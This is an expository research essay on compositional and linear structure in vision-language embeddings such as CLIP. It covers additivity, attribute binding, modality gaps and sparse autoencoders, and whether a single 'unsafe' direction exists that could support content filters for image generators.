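In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) name two obstacles to finding ideal words for images. The first is noise. The caption "a wet dog" mentions only a dog and its wetness, whereas a photograph of a wet dog also has a background, a pose and a light source, all of which affect the embedding. The second is sparsity. Anyone can write a caption for any combination of attributes, but some combinations, such as a ripe building, have no photographs. They had 30,338 MIT-States images for 28,175 combinations, or about one each even if the images were spread evenly.

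Geodesically decomposable embeddings (GDE) is a method that handles sparsity by averaging over the combinations that do occur. To reduce noise, it gives more weight to images that CLIP matches strongly to their own captions. It also accounts for the spherical geometry of CLIP's embeddings. The ordinary average of several points on a sphere lies inside it, and a sum of ideal words generally does not lie on the surface either.

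GDE starts from the intrinsic mean $\mu$, the point on the sphere with the smallest total squared distance to the image embeddings, measured along the surface. It then maps each embedding $u$ to the flat space that touches the sphere at $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{Log}_\mu(u)=\theta\,\frac{u-(\mu\cdot u)\mu}{\lVert u-(\mu\cdot u)\mu\rVert},\qquad \theta=\arccos(\mu\cdot u).$$

The result is an arrow that leaves $\mu$ in the direction of $u$ and whose length is the angle between them. A map of the Earth centred on the North Pole can work in the same way, with every distance from the pole correct and other distances stretched. In this flat space, the vector $t_{red}$ is the weighted average of the arrows for all red things, and $t_{car}$ is the average for all cars. To compose a red car, GDE adds them to get $t=t_{red}+t_{car}$ and maps the sum back to the sphere:

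$$\mathrm{Exp}_\mu(t)=\cos(\lVert t\rVert)\,\mu+\sin(\lVert t\rVert)\,\frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert}.$$

This is looser than exact additivity because the colour and object shifts no longer have to be at right angles. Any parallelogram in the flat space gives four valid points on the sphere. The curvature is also large enough to matter. According to the supplement to *Not Only Text*, the MIT-States images lie 0.78 radians (about 45 degrees) from their centre on average, and up to 80 degrees away. At 45 degrees, the distance along the surface is about 11% longer than its flat projection, and at 80 degrees it is about 42% longer.

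The resulting vectors work well on UT Zappos but badly on MIT-States. In the supplement, each method's score is the area under the curve of accuracy on combinations seen in training against accuracy on new ones. GDE scored 13.9 on UT Zappos, compared with 4.4 for zero-shot captions. On MIT-States it scored 8.6, compared with 11.1 for the captions, even though GDE had labelled training images and the captions had none. GDE may do better on UT Zappos because that dataset has about 120 images per combination. Weighting images by how well they match their captions made little difference, since equal weights gave 13.6 on UT Zappos and 8.2 on MIT-States.

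Berasi and colleagues report that GDE classifies combinations better than its plain linear counterpart. In the supplement, GDE has a large advantage on MERU, a model whose embeddings lie on a hyperbolic surface, scoring 4.7 against 0.7 on UT Zappos and 3.3 against 1.4 on MIT-States. But a hyperbolic surface curves the opposite way from a sphere and has no outer limit, so flat averaging could work much worse for MERU than for CLIP.

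They also fed composed vectors to an image generator. Scaling up the vector for "burnt" produced an increasingly burnt pizza. Other vectors added unwanted content. "Inflated" produced round objects, and "boat" produced water, even when combined with "desert". "Tiger" plus "horse" produced something close to a zebra, and "dog" plus "forest" something close to a bear. Averaging over photographs of boats also captures the water in them, and geometry cannot separate the two if they always occur together.

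*Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) compares an image with the attribute's vector and the object's vector separately, then adds the two scores. With plain inner products in a flat space, this is the same as comparing the image with the sum of the vectors, but on curved surfaces the two can differ. Vaish and colleagues found that the separate vectors are enough to recognise new combinations, so it may not be necessary to compose the pairs. They found the same for DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. This complicates the explanation from conditional independence, which depends on captions. DINOv2 must have acquired its structure in some other way, and CLIP's image encoder might have too.

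### How much of the variation is additive?

Classification accuracy can be high even when sums of attribute vectors fit the embeddings poorly, so Uselis and colleagues measured the fit directly. They avoided the sparsity problem by using datasets that contain every combination of attributes. PUG-Animal has 39,168 rendered images covering all combinations of 68 characters, 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three textures. dSprites has simple coloured shapes, and MPI3D has photographs of objects on a robotic arm. They tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families.

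Their score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the additive fit accounts for. With $\hat f(x)$ for the sum of the attribute vectors of image $x$ and $\bar f$ for the mean embedding, it is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\lVert f(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert f(x)-\bar f\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means that every embedding is exactly a sum of attribute vectors, and 0 means that the sums match the embeddings no better than the overall mean does.

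The paper changes the embeddings in two ways before computing $R^2$. First, it trains linear classifiers for the attributes and projects the embeddings onto the space spanned by the classifiers' weights, which discards whatever the model encodes beyond the labelled attributes. Second, it whitens the projected embeddings, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. Without whitening, one prominent attribute can dominate the score. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the embedding contains no information about the second attribute, yet $R^2$ is 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after. If the embeddings are exactly additive, the score is 1 with or without whitening.

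The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6. An encoder with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset, and always lower than the trained models. The high end of that baseline shows that some additivity arises without training. Recolouring or moving a shape changes the pixels in a regular way, and a random network presumably preserves part of that regularity.

An $R^2$ of 0.5 still leaves a large error. Because $R^2$ is based on squared distances, the typical distance between an embedding and its additive fit is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 71%, of the typical distance between an embedding and the overall mean. Across the whole range of scores, this figure is between 63% and 77%. The projection has already removed everything in the image that the labels don't cover, so the error lies within the part of the embedding that carries the attributes. However, whitening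 gives minor directions as much weight as major ones, so the fit could look better in the original space.

Models with a higher $R^2$ also recognised new combinations more accurately on all three datasets. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on held-out ones. The trend was the same when they trained on 0.1% or 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was already near its ceiling. This correlation agrees with the theorem's prediction, but the models also differ in size and training data, so better training could raise both $R^2$ and accuracy without one causing the other.

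Real photographs gave similar results. ImageNet-AO contains images of unusual adjective–noun combinations and was released after the CLIP models, so few of these combinations are likely to have been in their training data. Uselis and colleagues kept the 80 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns, which left 3,243 images for 6,400 possible pairs. Simple averaging doesn't work when so many pairs have no image, so they found the attribute vectors by least squares. They used captions as classifiers. Higher $R^2$ again went with higher accuracy, and the untrained encoder had an $R^2$ below 0.1. The fit varied widely between individual images. In SigLIP 2, the best-fitting images mostly scored above 0.75 and the worst below 0.10, and both groups included correctly and incorrectly classified images.

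### Are the directions at right angles?

The theorem on new combinations predicts that the vectors of different attributes are at right angles. To test this, Uselis and colleagues computed the average absolute cosine between the vectors of different attributes, using all the values of each attribute. It was about 0.09 to 0.12, which corresponds to angles of 83 to 85 degrees. The untrained encoder averaged 0.32, or about 71 degrees, so training seems to push the attributes apart. They still aren't independent, since two random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

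Within a single attribute, such as between "small" and "large", the average absolute cosine was 0.53 to 0.55. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and the gap between this average and the lower one between attributes is partly arithmetic. The vectors for an attribute's values sum to zero, so if there are two values, their vectors point in exactly opposite directions and have an absolute cosine of 1. If there are three values with equally long vectors, the absolute cosine between any two is 0.5. Several attributes in these datasets have only two or three values. On ImageNet-AO, which has 80 values per attribute, CLIP's averages within attributes were 0.10 for nouns and 0.14 for adjectives, compared with 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

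The values of an attribute also tend to occupy few dimensions. In an OpenCLIP model, one dimension captured at least 95% of the variation among the six sizes in dSprites, and four captured that much among the ten vertical positions in MPI3D. Unordered attributes such as characters need more dimensions. A system can therefore represent a change in size fairly well as movement along one line, but not a change from one animal to another.

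### One direction for each kind of image

PUG-Animal, dSprites and MPI3D each have a single visual style, so an $R^2$ from any one of them can't show whether the same vectors would work on images in other styles. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this on 46 vision encoders and ten changes of attribute, including two to three, clean to dirty, and young to old. They divided the images for each change into kinds, which they call regimes, such as handwritten digits, raised fingers, drawn dots and rendered spheres for two to three.

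Photographs that differ in exactly one attribute are very rare, so the researchers built approximate pairs. Within each regime, they matched images of two objects with images of three to minimize the total distance between the paired embeddings. Each pair gives a shift in the embedding from two objects to three. The researchers compared each shift with the average of the other shifts in the same regime, and with the average shift from every other regime. As a baseline, they repeated the comparisons with random pairs of images.

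The shifts agreed better than chance in 99.1% of cases within a regime, but in 52.2% of cases between regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern *fragmented linearity*, meaning that a model has a consistent direction for each kind of image, but the directions differ between kinds.

How often a direction carries over depends heavily on the attribute. The direction from dry to wet carried over detectably in only 18.3% of cases, and the direction from two to three in 46.9%. The rate was 81.7% for ancient to modern, 94.6% for young to old, and 99.3% for dog to horse. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a direction carries over when the visual cues stay the same. A horse has the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles mark age on both faces and hands, but three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no such cue. By that reasoning, a direction for an abstract category should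 carry over less well than one for a particular object.

These percentages pool all 46 encoders, and CLIP-style models do considerably better than models trained only to predict category labels. The table gives the cosines for one example of each type. Each attribute has four regimes, so there are 12 ordered pairs of different regimes.

| Change | Model | Cosine within a regime | Detectable cosines between regimes | Pairs with no detectable match |
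|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to three | Supervised | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 | 8 of 12 |
| | CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 0 of 12 |
| | SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 | 0 of 12 |
| Clean to dirty | Supervised | 0.20–0.52 | 0.05 | 11 of 12 |
| | CLIP | 0.35–0.62 | 0.09–0.25 | 1 of 12 |
| | SigLIP | 0.36–0.66 | 0.13–0.28 | 1 of 12 |

For all ten changes, encoders with stronger agreement within regimes also had stronger agreement between regimes. Captions may explain some of the agreement between regimes, since the word "three" occurs with both fingers and digits, but they can't explain all of it. For the change from clean to dirty, MAE, a model trained without text to fill in missing patches of images, has cosines of 0.57 and 0.61 between kitchens and other rooms, compared with 0.25 and 0.19 for CLIP.

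### Detectable directions can be weak

A statistically significant cosine can be tiny. The supervised model's direction from two to three dots passes the test on raised fingers with a cosine of 0.04, an angle of nearly 88 degrees. A test with enough images can distinguish even that from zero, but adding the dots vector to an embedding of two fingers would hardly turn it into an embedding of three. CLIP's cosine of 0.25 between kitchens and rooms is larger, but the direction still accounts for only about 6% of the squared length of a typical shift.

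The raw cosines also exaggerate the disagreement between regimes, because the matched pairs are imperfect. A photograph of a clean kitchen and one of a dirty kitchen also differ in layout and lighting, which lowers the cosine even within a regime. A rough correction is to divide the cosine between two regimes by the cosine within the regime that supplies the test images. For CLIP, the direction from fingers has a cosine of 0.25 with the shifts for spheres, which have a cosine of 0.72 with their own direction. The ratio is 0.35, so the two average directions are about 70 degrees apart. For SigLIP's best pair, dots and spheres, the same estimate gives about 45 degrees, so even these two directions for "three" are related but not the same.

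Failing to detect a direction doesn't prove that none exists. For the MIT-States attributes, Sonthalia and colleagues had 30 images per regime and value. They also used a stricter significance threshold for attributes with more regimes, from about 0.003 with four regimes to 0.0005 with ten, so the 18.3% for dry to wet is not strictly comparable with the 81.7% for ancient to modern.

A more practical test is to use a direction from one regime as a classifier in another. Sonthalia and colleagues did this for three of the changes, and accuracy was higher in the models whose directions agreed better across regimes. The classifier also needed a threshold to separate "two" from "three", which they set using the mean embedding of a few images from the new regime, five for each value. A filter that carries both its direction and its threshold over from photographs to drawings lacks this calibration.

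## What does a sum of attributes fail to capture?

The tests so far mostly used captions and pictures of one main object, such as a red car or a wet dog. A scene with two objects is harder for a sum. Write $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ for the vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere. If an embedding is the overall mean plus one vector for each colour and shape in the scene, then

$$\underbrace{u_0+r+c+b+s}_{\text{red cube, blue sphere}}=\underbrace{u_0+b+c+r+s}_{\text{blue cube, red sphere}},$$

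because the order of addition makes no difference. The sum contains the colours and the shapes but not the binding, meaning which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call a model with this defect a bag-of-words model.

A sum can express binding if its parts are finer. Suppose the colour of the cube and the colour of the sphere are separate attributes, each with its own vectors. The first scene is then $u_0+r_{cube}+b_{sphere}$, and swapping the colours moves the embedding by

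$$(b_{cube}-r_{cube})-(b_{sphere}-r_{sphere}).$$

This is the shift from red to blue for the cube, minus the corresponding shift for the sphere. If every object had the same colour shift, the difference would be zero and the two scenes would have the same representation. So the shared colour direction that makes ideal words convenient also removes the information about which colour belongs to which object, and part of what looked like a poor additive fit could be useful information.

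### Each encoder keeps the binding

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tests whether OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model encodes which attributes belong to which object. It uses three sets of rendered scenes with two objects each. CLEVR has coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE have coloured or textured animals. In PUG:SPAR, blue animals always stand on the left and red ones on the right, so a classifier could find an animal's colour from its position. PUG:SPARE was built for the paper to remove this shortcut.

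For each image, they checked whether the correct caption had a higher cosine similarity to the image than a caption with the colours swapped. They also trained linear classifiers (probes) to predict the colour of a given object from the image embedding alone or from the text embedding alone. The last two columns of the table show two attempts to repair the caption test. All scores are for combinations that were not in the training data.

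| | Correct caption chosen | Image probe | Text probe | Caption chosen, with linear map | Caption chosen, encoders retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% | 100% |

On the caption test, CLIP does little better than a coin toss, yet the probes are almost always right.

The paper's baseline for the probes, random guessing among eight colours (about 12% correct), is too low. A probe that could tell which two colours were in a CLEVR scene, but not which object had which, would score about 56%, because the objects share a colour in one scene out of eight and it would guess correctly in half of the others. The paper's control experiment, in which Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to recognise which colours were present, is a stricter comparison. Probes on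 these encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for text, the latter presumably because word order affects a Transformer's output whether or not training rewards it. The 100% for text is therefore less impressive than it looks, while the image result (96% against 66%) is stronger evidence.

Binding gets harder to read from an image as the number of objects grows. In scenes of up to ten objects, the accuracy of text probes stayed above 80%, but that of image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. Another test was whether a classifier could tell if a picture of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. A bag of words could reveal the red sphere only through very precise counts. With 35 objects in all, the number of red objects plus the number of spheres would be 36 instead of 35, because the red sphere counts twice. A classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was right more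 than 80% of the time for scenes of up to 35 objects, whereas one using captions did no better than chance.

### A linear map recovers much of it

If both embeddings contain the binding, comparing them must lose it. This happens if swapping the colours moves the text embedding in a direction where image embeddings don't vary. The two captions then have different embeddings, but they are ranked in the same order for every image.

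Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix $A$ that changes the text embeddings, so that the score is $v\cdot Au$ instead of $v\cdot u$. Both encoders stayed frozen, $A$ started as the identity, and the training batches included swapped captions as wrong answers. A matrix can turn the text's binding directions towards the image's, but it can't add information that the text embedding lacks. With the matrix, accuracy on the caption test rose to 94–97%, and the cosine between the weights of the image probes and the text probes rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

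Gains on real photographs were smaller. For these tests, the researchers used the smaller ViT-B/32 model and trained the map on captions from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. Other researchers had made NegCLIP by fully retraining CLIP with similar wrong captions.

| | CLIP | With linear map | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations between objects | 63% | 82% | 81% |
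| SugarCrepe, swapped captions | 62% | 74% | 75% |

The map does about as well as full retraining, which suggests that most of what the model gains from retraining was already in the embeddings. But neither method comes close to the synthetic results, and about three in ten attribute choices are still wrong. Perhaps the binding in a cluttered photograph is weaker, or isn't linear. The map also makes CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

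### Is a single cosine enough?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem comes from the geometry of the embedding space and that no training can solve it. They list four things that a space of unit vectors compared by cosine should represent: basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. They claim in the abstract that no such space can correctly represent any two of these at once. Their proofs pair basic content with each of the other three.

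The proof for binding assumes that the embedding of a picture of two objects is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, rescaled to length 1. It also assumes that a red cube's embedding is the cube's embedding plus a multiple of the text embedding of "red", and that adding the same vector to the sphere's embedding gives the embedding of a red sphere. The correct and swapped scenes must then have the same embedding, because both are the rescaled sum of $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$.

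Neither assumption follows from the requirements. The requirements are inequalities, for example that a picture of a cube and a sphere must match "cube" better than "cone". Many vectors satisfy them, and the proof picks the one that maximises a particular objective. The assumption about "red" restates the shared colour shift, so it nearly assumes the conclusion. Kang and colleagues add random noise and find that the cosine between the two scenes stays near 1. However, they require only that the cosine be *below* 1, and a trained model's departures from a shared shift need not be random.

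In fact, one can satisfy the content and binding requirements together. Give every object, every attribute and every pairing of the two its own unit vector, all at right angles to each other, and place a red cube at

$$v_{red\,cube}\propto c+0.3\,r+0.3\,w_{red\,cube}.$$

If the embeddings of the words "cube" and "red" are $c$ and $r$, every picture matches the right object, and red things match "red" better than blue things do. Two cubes of different colours are also closer to each other than to a sphere. When two objects are added together, as in the proof, the correct and swapped scenes have a cosine of about 0.92. With captions built in the same way and a temperature of 0.01, the gap of 0.08 gives odds of about 2,000 to one in favour of the correct caption.

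This construction needs 2,000 pairing vectors for just a hundred objects and twenty colours, but a 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 vectors at right angles to each other. A real model therefore has to let the pairings overlap or leave some out, probably the rare ones. I think this shortage of dimensions is a better argument for pessimism than the proof.

The proof about spatial relations uses three images and three captions. The first image fits all three captions, the second fits only the first two, and the third fits only the last. The proof moves each image towards the captions that fit it and away from the others by the same amount. This makes the spatial parts of the second and third images exact opposites, so the first image can't resemble both. The contradiction disappears if images only move towards the captions that fit them.

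Kang and colleagues conclude that "not a cat" must be the exact opposite of "a cat". "Not a cat" and "not a dog" would then be no more similar than "a cat" and "a dog", although they overlap much more in meaning. This problem goes away if all negations share a vector $n$ at right angles to the concepts, so that "not a cat" is $(n-cat)/\sqrt{2}$. Its cosine is then −0.71 with "a cat", 0 with "a dog" and 0.5 with "not a dog", which is the required order.

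Kang and colleagues also state that retraining or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings won't help. Koishigarina's results contradict this for binding, at least in simple scenes. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic scenes and scored 25.5% on the WhatsUp test, where chance is 25%. They then replaced the single cosine with a grid of cosines between every text token and every image patch, and trained a small network to score the grid. This raised the WhatsUp score to 62.6%. Another version, trained on photographs, scored 39.9% on a CLEVR binding test, where the underlying CLIP model scored 20.2% and chance is 25%. Keeping the patches and tokens clearly helps, but this method still gets most of the CLEVR test wrong.

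### A green house and a greenhouse

The meaning of a phrase can also depend on how its words combine when it describes only one object. For example, "a green house" can suggest a greenhouse. Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a photo of a green house" and found that the noun affected what "green" meant in the pictures. They then computed ideal words from captions for five colours and four objects, and generated pictures from the sum of the mean and the ideal words for "green" and "house". These pictures showed green-coloured houses. Sums with other colours, and with "bike" instead of "house", also gave the intended pictures. The demonstration covers only a handful of images and uses the text encoder's token states rather than the joint embedding.

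Averaging restores the colour because "green" means a colour in front of most objects. It dilutes the greenhouse without removing it entirely. The embedding of "a green house" still counts towards both the average for "green" and the average for "house", so its weight in the final sum is

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac15-\tfrac1{20}=40\%.$$

It also makes up 20% of the sum for "green bike". With twenty colours and twenty objects, it would make up just under 10% of its own sum.

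People looking for greenhouses would be worse off with the sum. It can also make a content filter flag harmless phrases and miss harmful ones. "Water pistol" is harmless, but "pistol" on its own suggests a weapon, so a sum may score the phrase too high. "Angel dust" is a street name for the drug PCP, though neither word on its own has anything to do with drugs. Averaging over angels and dusty objects would remove the drug meaning, which the filter needs.

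### Why images and text can stay apart

A direction estimated from captions must also work on images, despite the modality gap between text and image embeddings. The garment search worked because, as Trager and colleagues point out, only the differences between embeddings have to match across modalities.

To see why, write an image embedding as $v=m_{img}+a$ and a caption embedding as $u=m_{txt}+d$. The offsets $m_{img}$ and $m_{txt}$ are the same for all images and all captions, and $a$ and $d$ depend on the content. For one image and two captions,

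$$v\cdot u_1-v\cdot u_2=v\cdot(d_1-d_2),$$

so the text offset cancels. If the offsets are also at right angles to the content, then $v\cdot u=m_{img}\cdot m_{txt}+a\cdot d$. The first term is the same for every image–caption pair and cancels from every fraction in CLIP's loss. Training therefore has little reason to close the gap, except that the offsets take up some of each vector's fixed length.

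The gap does matter for a threshold applied to both captions and images. Suppose every image embedding has a component of 0.5 along some axis, every caption embedding has −0.5, and the content lies at right angles to that axis. If the contents of two inputs have a cosine of $x$, the full embeddings have a cosine of $0.25+0.75x$ for two captions but $-0.25+0.75x$ for an image and a caption. A caption loosely related to "a violent scene" ($x=0.2$) then scores 0.40, while a closely related photograph ($x=0.8$) scores 0.35, so a threshold of 0.38 would flag the caption and miss the photograph.

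A separate threshold for images can correct for a constant offset. The binding failure is more serious because there the differences themselves seem to point in different directions. The low cosines between the probes are only indirect evidence, since many sets of weights can separate the same classes in a high-dimensional space. But one matrix both aligned the probes and repaired the caption test, which is hard to explain if the differences already matched.

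### Learned directions mostly fire for one modality

All the directions so far came from attributes that someone had listed in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can find directions without such a list. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 COCO embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. AIMv2 is an autoregressive model, meaning that it learns by predicting the next piece of its input.

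The autoencoder turns an embedding $x$ into a list of activations $z$, and then approximates $x$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$z=\Pi(xW+b),\qquad x\approx zD.$$

Each row of $D$ is one direction, which the paper calls a concept. The operation $\Pi$ keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so only a few concepts contribute to each embedding. For each concept, Papadimitriou and colleagues computed the share of its average activation that comes from images:

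$$\text{modality score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{img}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{img}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{txt}[z_i]}.$$

Most scores were close to 0 or 1 in all four models, so most concepts activate almost only for text or almost only for images. Giving more weight to the concepts with the highest average activation, which the paper calls energy, made the split even sharper.

This doesn't mean the directions themselves encode modality. When the researchers used each concept's direction to classify embeddings as image or text, many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They attribute the apparent contradiction to the cut-off in $\Pi$. For example, a concept's activation before the cut-off might usually be 0.30 for matching captions and 0.26 for matching images. If only values above 0.28 survive, the concept will usually fire only for captions, although the two values hardly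 differ. How often a concept fires for images therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, not only on CLIP.

If image concepts and text concepts are mostly separate, something must still connect a picture of a surfboard with its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such connections with a *Bridge Score*. For image concept $i$ and text concept $j$, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z^{img}_i\,z^{txt}_j\big]\;(D_i\cdot D_j),$$

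where the average is over matching image–caption pairs. The first factor is large if the two concepts tend to be active together, and the second if their directions are similar. A visual concept for surfboards, for example, has high scores with several text concepts for related descriptions.

The Bridge Score isn't adjusted for how common a concept is. If two concepts both fire with strength 0.5 in 10% of the pairs and have a cosine of 0.6, they score 0.015. Two rarer concepts that fire with the same strength in 1% of the pairs score 0.00225, even with a cosine of 0.9. A list of the strongest bridges will therefore mostly contain everyday content.

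Rare concepts are also less reliable. In SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 concepts accounted for about 99% of the total activation. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, the average similarity between matched concepts was 0.92 for these 512 but only 0.16 for the full set. The unstable concepts included sensible but uncommon ones, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. Violence is presumably uncommon in COCO too, so a "violence" concept might not reappear if such an autoencoder were retrained.

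In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) tried to improve the concepts during training. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a chat model that accepts pictures, where one autoencoder can process image patches and text tokens together. In an ordinary autoencoder, a concept for a park bench might also fire on the grass. Their method groups neighbouring patches that attend to each other, then rewards concepts that cover a whole group and penalises those that spread over several. At layer 15, the overlap between concepts and coherent image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match.

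The new terms apply only to image patches, but the share of concepts with matching visual and verbal explanations also rose, by 4.3% at layer 5. The gain is modest, and language models both wrote the explanations and judged whether they matched. The result also can't show whether CLIP has shared directions, because a chat model's internal states come from further training on top of its image encoder.

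### Harm that depends on who does what to whom

A sum of attributes gives the same embedding to a photograph of a man hitting a punching bag beside a child and a photograph of a man hitting a child beside a punching bag, because both contain a man, a child, a punching bag and a blow. A filter that compares photographs with captions may also fail to separate them, since CLIP handles swapped colours badly. A classifier trained on image embeddings has a better chance, because Koishigarina and colleagues found binding there with their probes. But they probed for the colours and textures of rendered objects, and recognising who is hitting whom in a real photograph could be much harder.

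Even simple detection is difficult in crowded images. If an image embedding is a sum of $n$ orthogonal object vectors of equal length, its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.35 for eight objects. Kang and colleagues found that the average cosine between a COCO photograph and the names of its objects fell as the number of objects grew. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about as low as the cosine between those names and images of random noise. A detector that uses a cosine threshold for "knife" could therefore miss a knife in a busy kitchen.

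A defender who estimates a "violence" direction from a list of words, as some safeguards for image generators do, gets a direction in text space. That direction may rank images well if violence shifts text and image embeddings in the same way, but the threshold still has to be set using images. For harm that depends on binding, the direction itself may be wrong, and changing the threshold won't fix that. The defender would have to fit the direction to labelled images, or train a map between the two modalities on examples with the roles swapped.

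## Is there one "unsafe" direction?

It would suit a defender if "unsafe" worked like "red" in a tidy grid of cars and houses. Violence, pornography, hate and fraud would then share one direction, or at least one small subspace, and deleting it from an embedding would delete the harm. Many systems assume something like this. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), a method for training image generators, takes the average text embedding of some safe descriptions, subtracts the average for unsafe ones, and uses the difference as its safety direction:

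$$v_{safe}=\frac{\bar z_{safe}-\bar z_{unsafe}}{\lVert \bar z_{safe}-\bar z_{unsafe}\rVert}.$$

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) used CLIP as a single classifier for all kinds of "inappropriate" images and searched ImageNet with it. SAFREE, a safeguard for image generators, removes a whole "toxic subspace" from the prompt.

*Keep It CALM*, by Park, Lee and Shim, tests the assumption in the most detail and also proposes a defence that adapts to each prompt. They look for two properties in an unsafe subspace. One is *coverage*, meaning that it contains unsafe terms it wasn't built from, and the other is *selectivity*, meaning that deleting it leaves harmless terms unchanged. They used the pooled 768-dimensional embeddings from Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, which is CLIP's ViT-L/14. A chatbot wrote the seven lists of 30 harmful terms and their benign controls.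 Five more lists contain safety-adjacent terms from combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery.

### Do the harm categories overlap?

For each category, Park, Lee and Shim subtract the average embedding and keep the subspace spanned by the few directions along which the terms vary most. They compare two subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, which ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical).

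A category's subspace depends heavily on which terms happen to be on the list. Two separate samples of five terms from the same unsafe category have an overlap of only 0.342, rising to 0.563 for samples of ten. Benign categories do slightly better, at 0.372 and 0.618. (The paper also gives figures for two disjoint samples of 20, which a list of 30 can't supply.)

The overlap between different unsafe categories, such as violence and hate, is 0.028, only slightly more than the 0.021 between unrelated benign categories, such as food and furniture. The overlap is 0.076 between groups of dog breeds and about 0.01 between random subspaces.

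But this test can't detect the simplest kind of shared direction. Suppose every violent term and every sexual term were an ordinary term plus the same vector $s$. Subtracting each category's average would remove $s$ before the comparison. The low overlap shows that the differences among terms in one category are unrelated to those in another, but all the categories could still be displaced from harmless language in the same direction.

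### Six categories don't cover the seventh

The next test holds out one category, fits a subspace $U$ to the other six, and measures how much of the held-out terms it contains. The coverage of a term with embedding $x$ is the share of its squared length that lies inside the subspace:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x;U)=\frac{\lVert U^\top x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

The transfer ratio is the average coverage of the held-out category divided by the average for the other six. A ratio of 1 would mean that the subspace fits the held-out category, such as hate, as well as the six it came from. Park, Lee and Shim found that coverage was far lower for the held-out category than for the other six, and that adding dimensions didn't close the gap. The size of the gap varied between categories.

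Part of that gap is ordinary overfitting, because the subspace was computed from the "seen" terms. With 180 dimensions, it would contain all 180 of them exactly, whatever they meant. Repeating the held-out test on a benign category would show how much of the gap is specific to harmful terms. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to a defender who has to block terms that aren't on the list.

The number of dimensions needed is also large. To measure it, the paper uses the effective rank. If $p_j$ is the share of the variation along the $j$-th direction, then

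$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big).$$

The score is $m$ when variation is spread evenly over $m$ directions, so it is 1 when all the variation lies in one direction. A single unsafe category of 30 terms scores about 22 out of a maximum of 29, and all seven categories pooled, with 210 terms, score 187 out of a maximum of 209. The variation is therefore spread over most of the directions available.

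The pooled figure is only a rough estimate. Under the formula, seven sets with an effective rank of 22 can contribute at most 154 between them, and the differences between their averages can add at most six more. Thirty terms chosen to differ from each other would also score high, whatever their subject. Still, nothing in these results resembles a handful of dominant directions that a safeguard could easily delete.

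### A boundary with no clean direction behind it

A linear classifier nevertheless finds unsafe terms easily. Park, Lee and Shim trained one to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones such as "mountain", "chair" and "pizza". It caught 94.5% of the unsafe terms held out from training and flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms. But it also flagged 27.0% of the safety-adjacent terms, about 40 of 150.

The classifier wasn't trained on safety-adjacent terms, so it may have learned to tell grim subjects from everyday ones. Training it on surgery and boxing as harmless examples would probably reduce the false alarms. The lists also overlap. "Bleeding" and "skinning" are on both the unsafe and safety-adjacent lists, so no classifier can get them right on both, but they account for little more than one of the 27 points. "Doctor" and "cooking" are on both the safety-adjacent and ordinary lists.

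A flat boundary can work this well even if there is no unsafe direction to remove, although the boundary itself has a direction, the one perpendicular to it. In a made-up example, the average ordinary term is at the origin and each of the seven harm categories has its own unit vector, all at right angles. A term's seven coordinates add up to 1 for every unsafe term and 0 for ordinary ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly.

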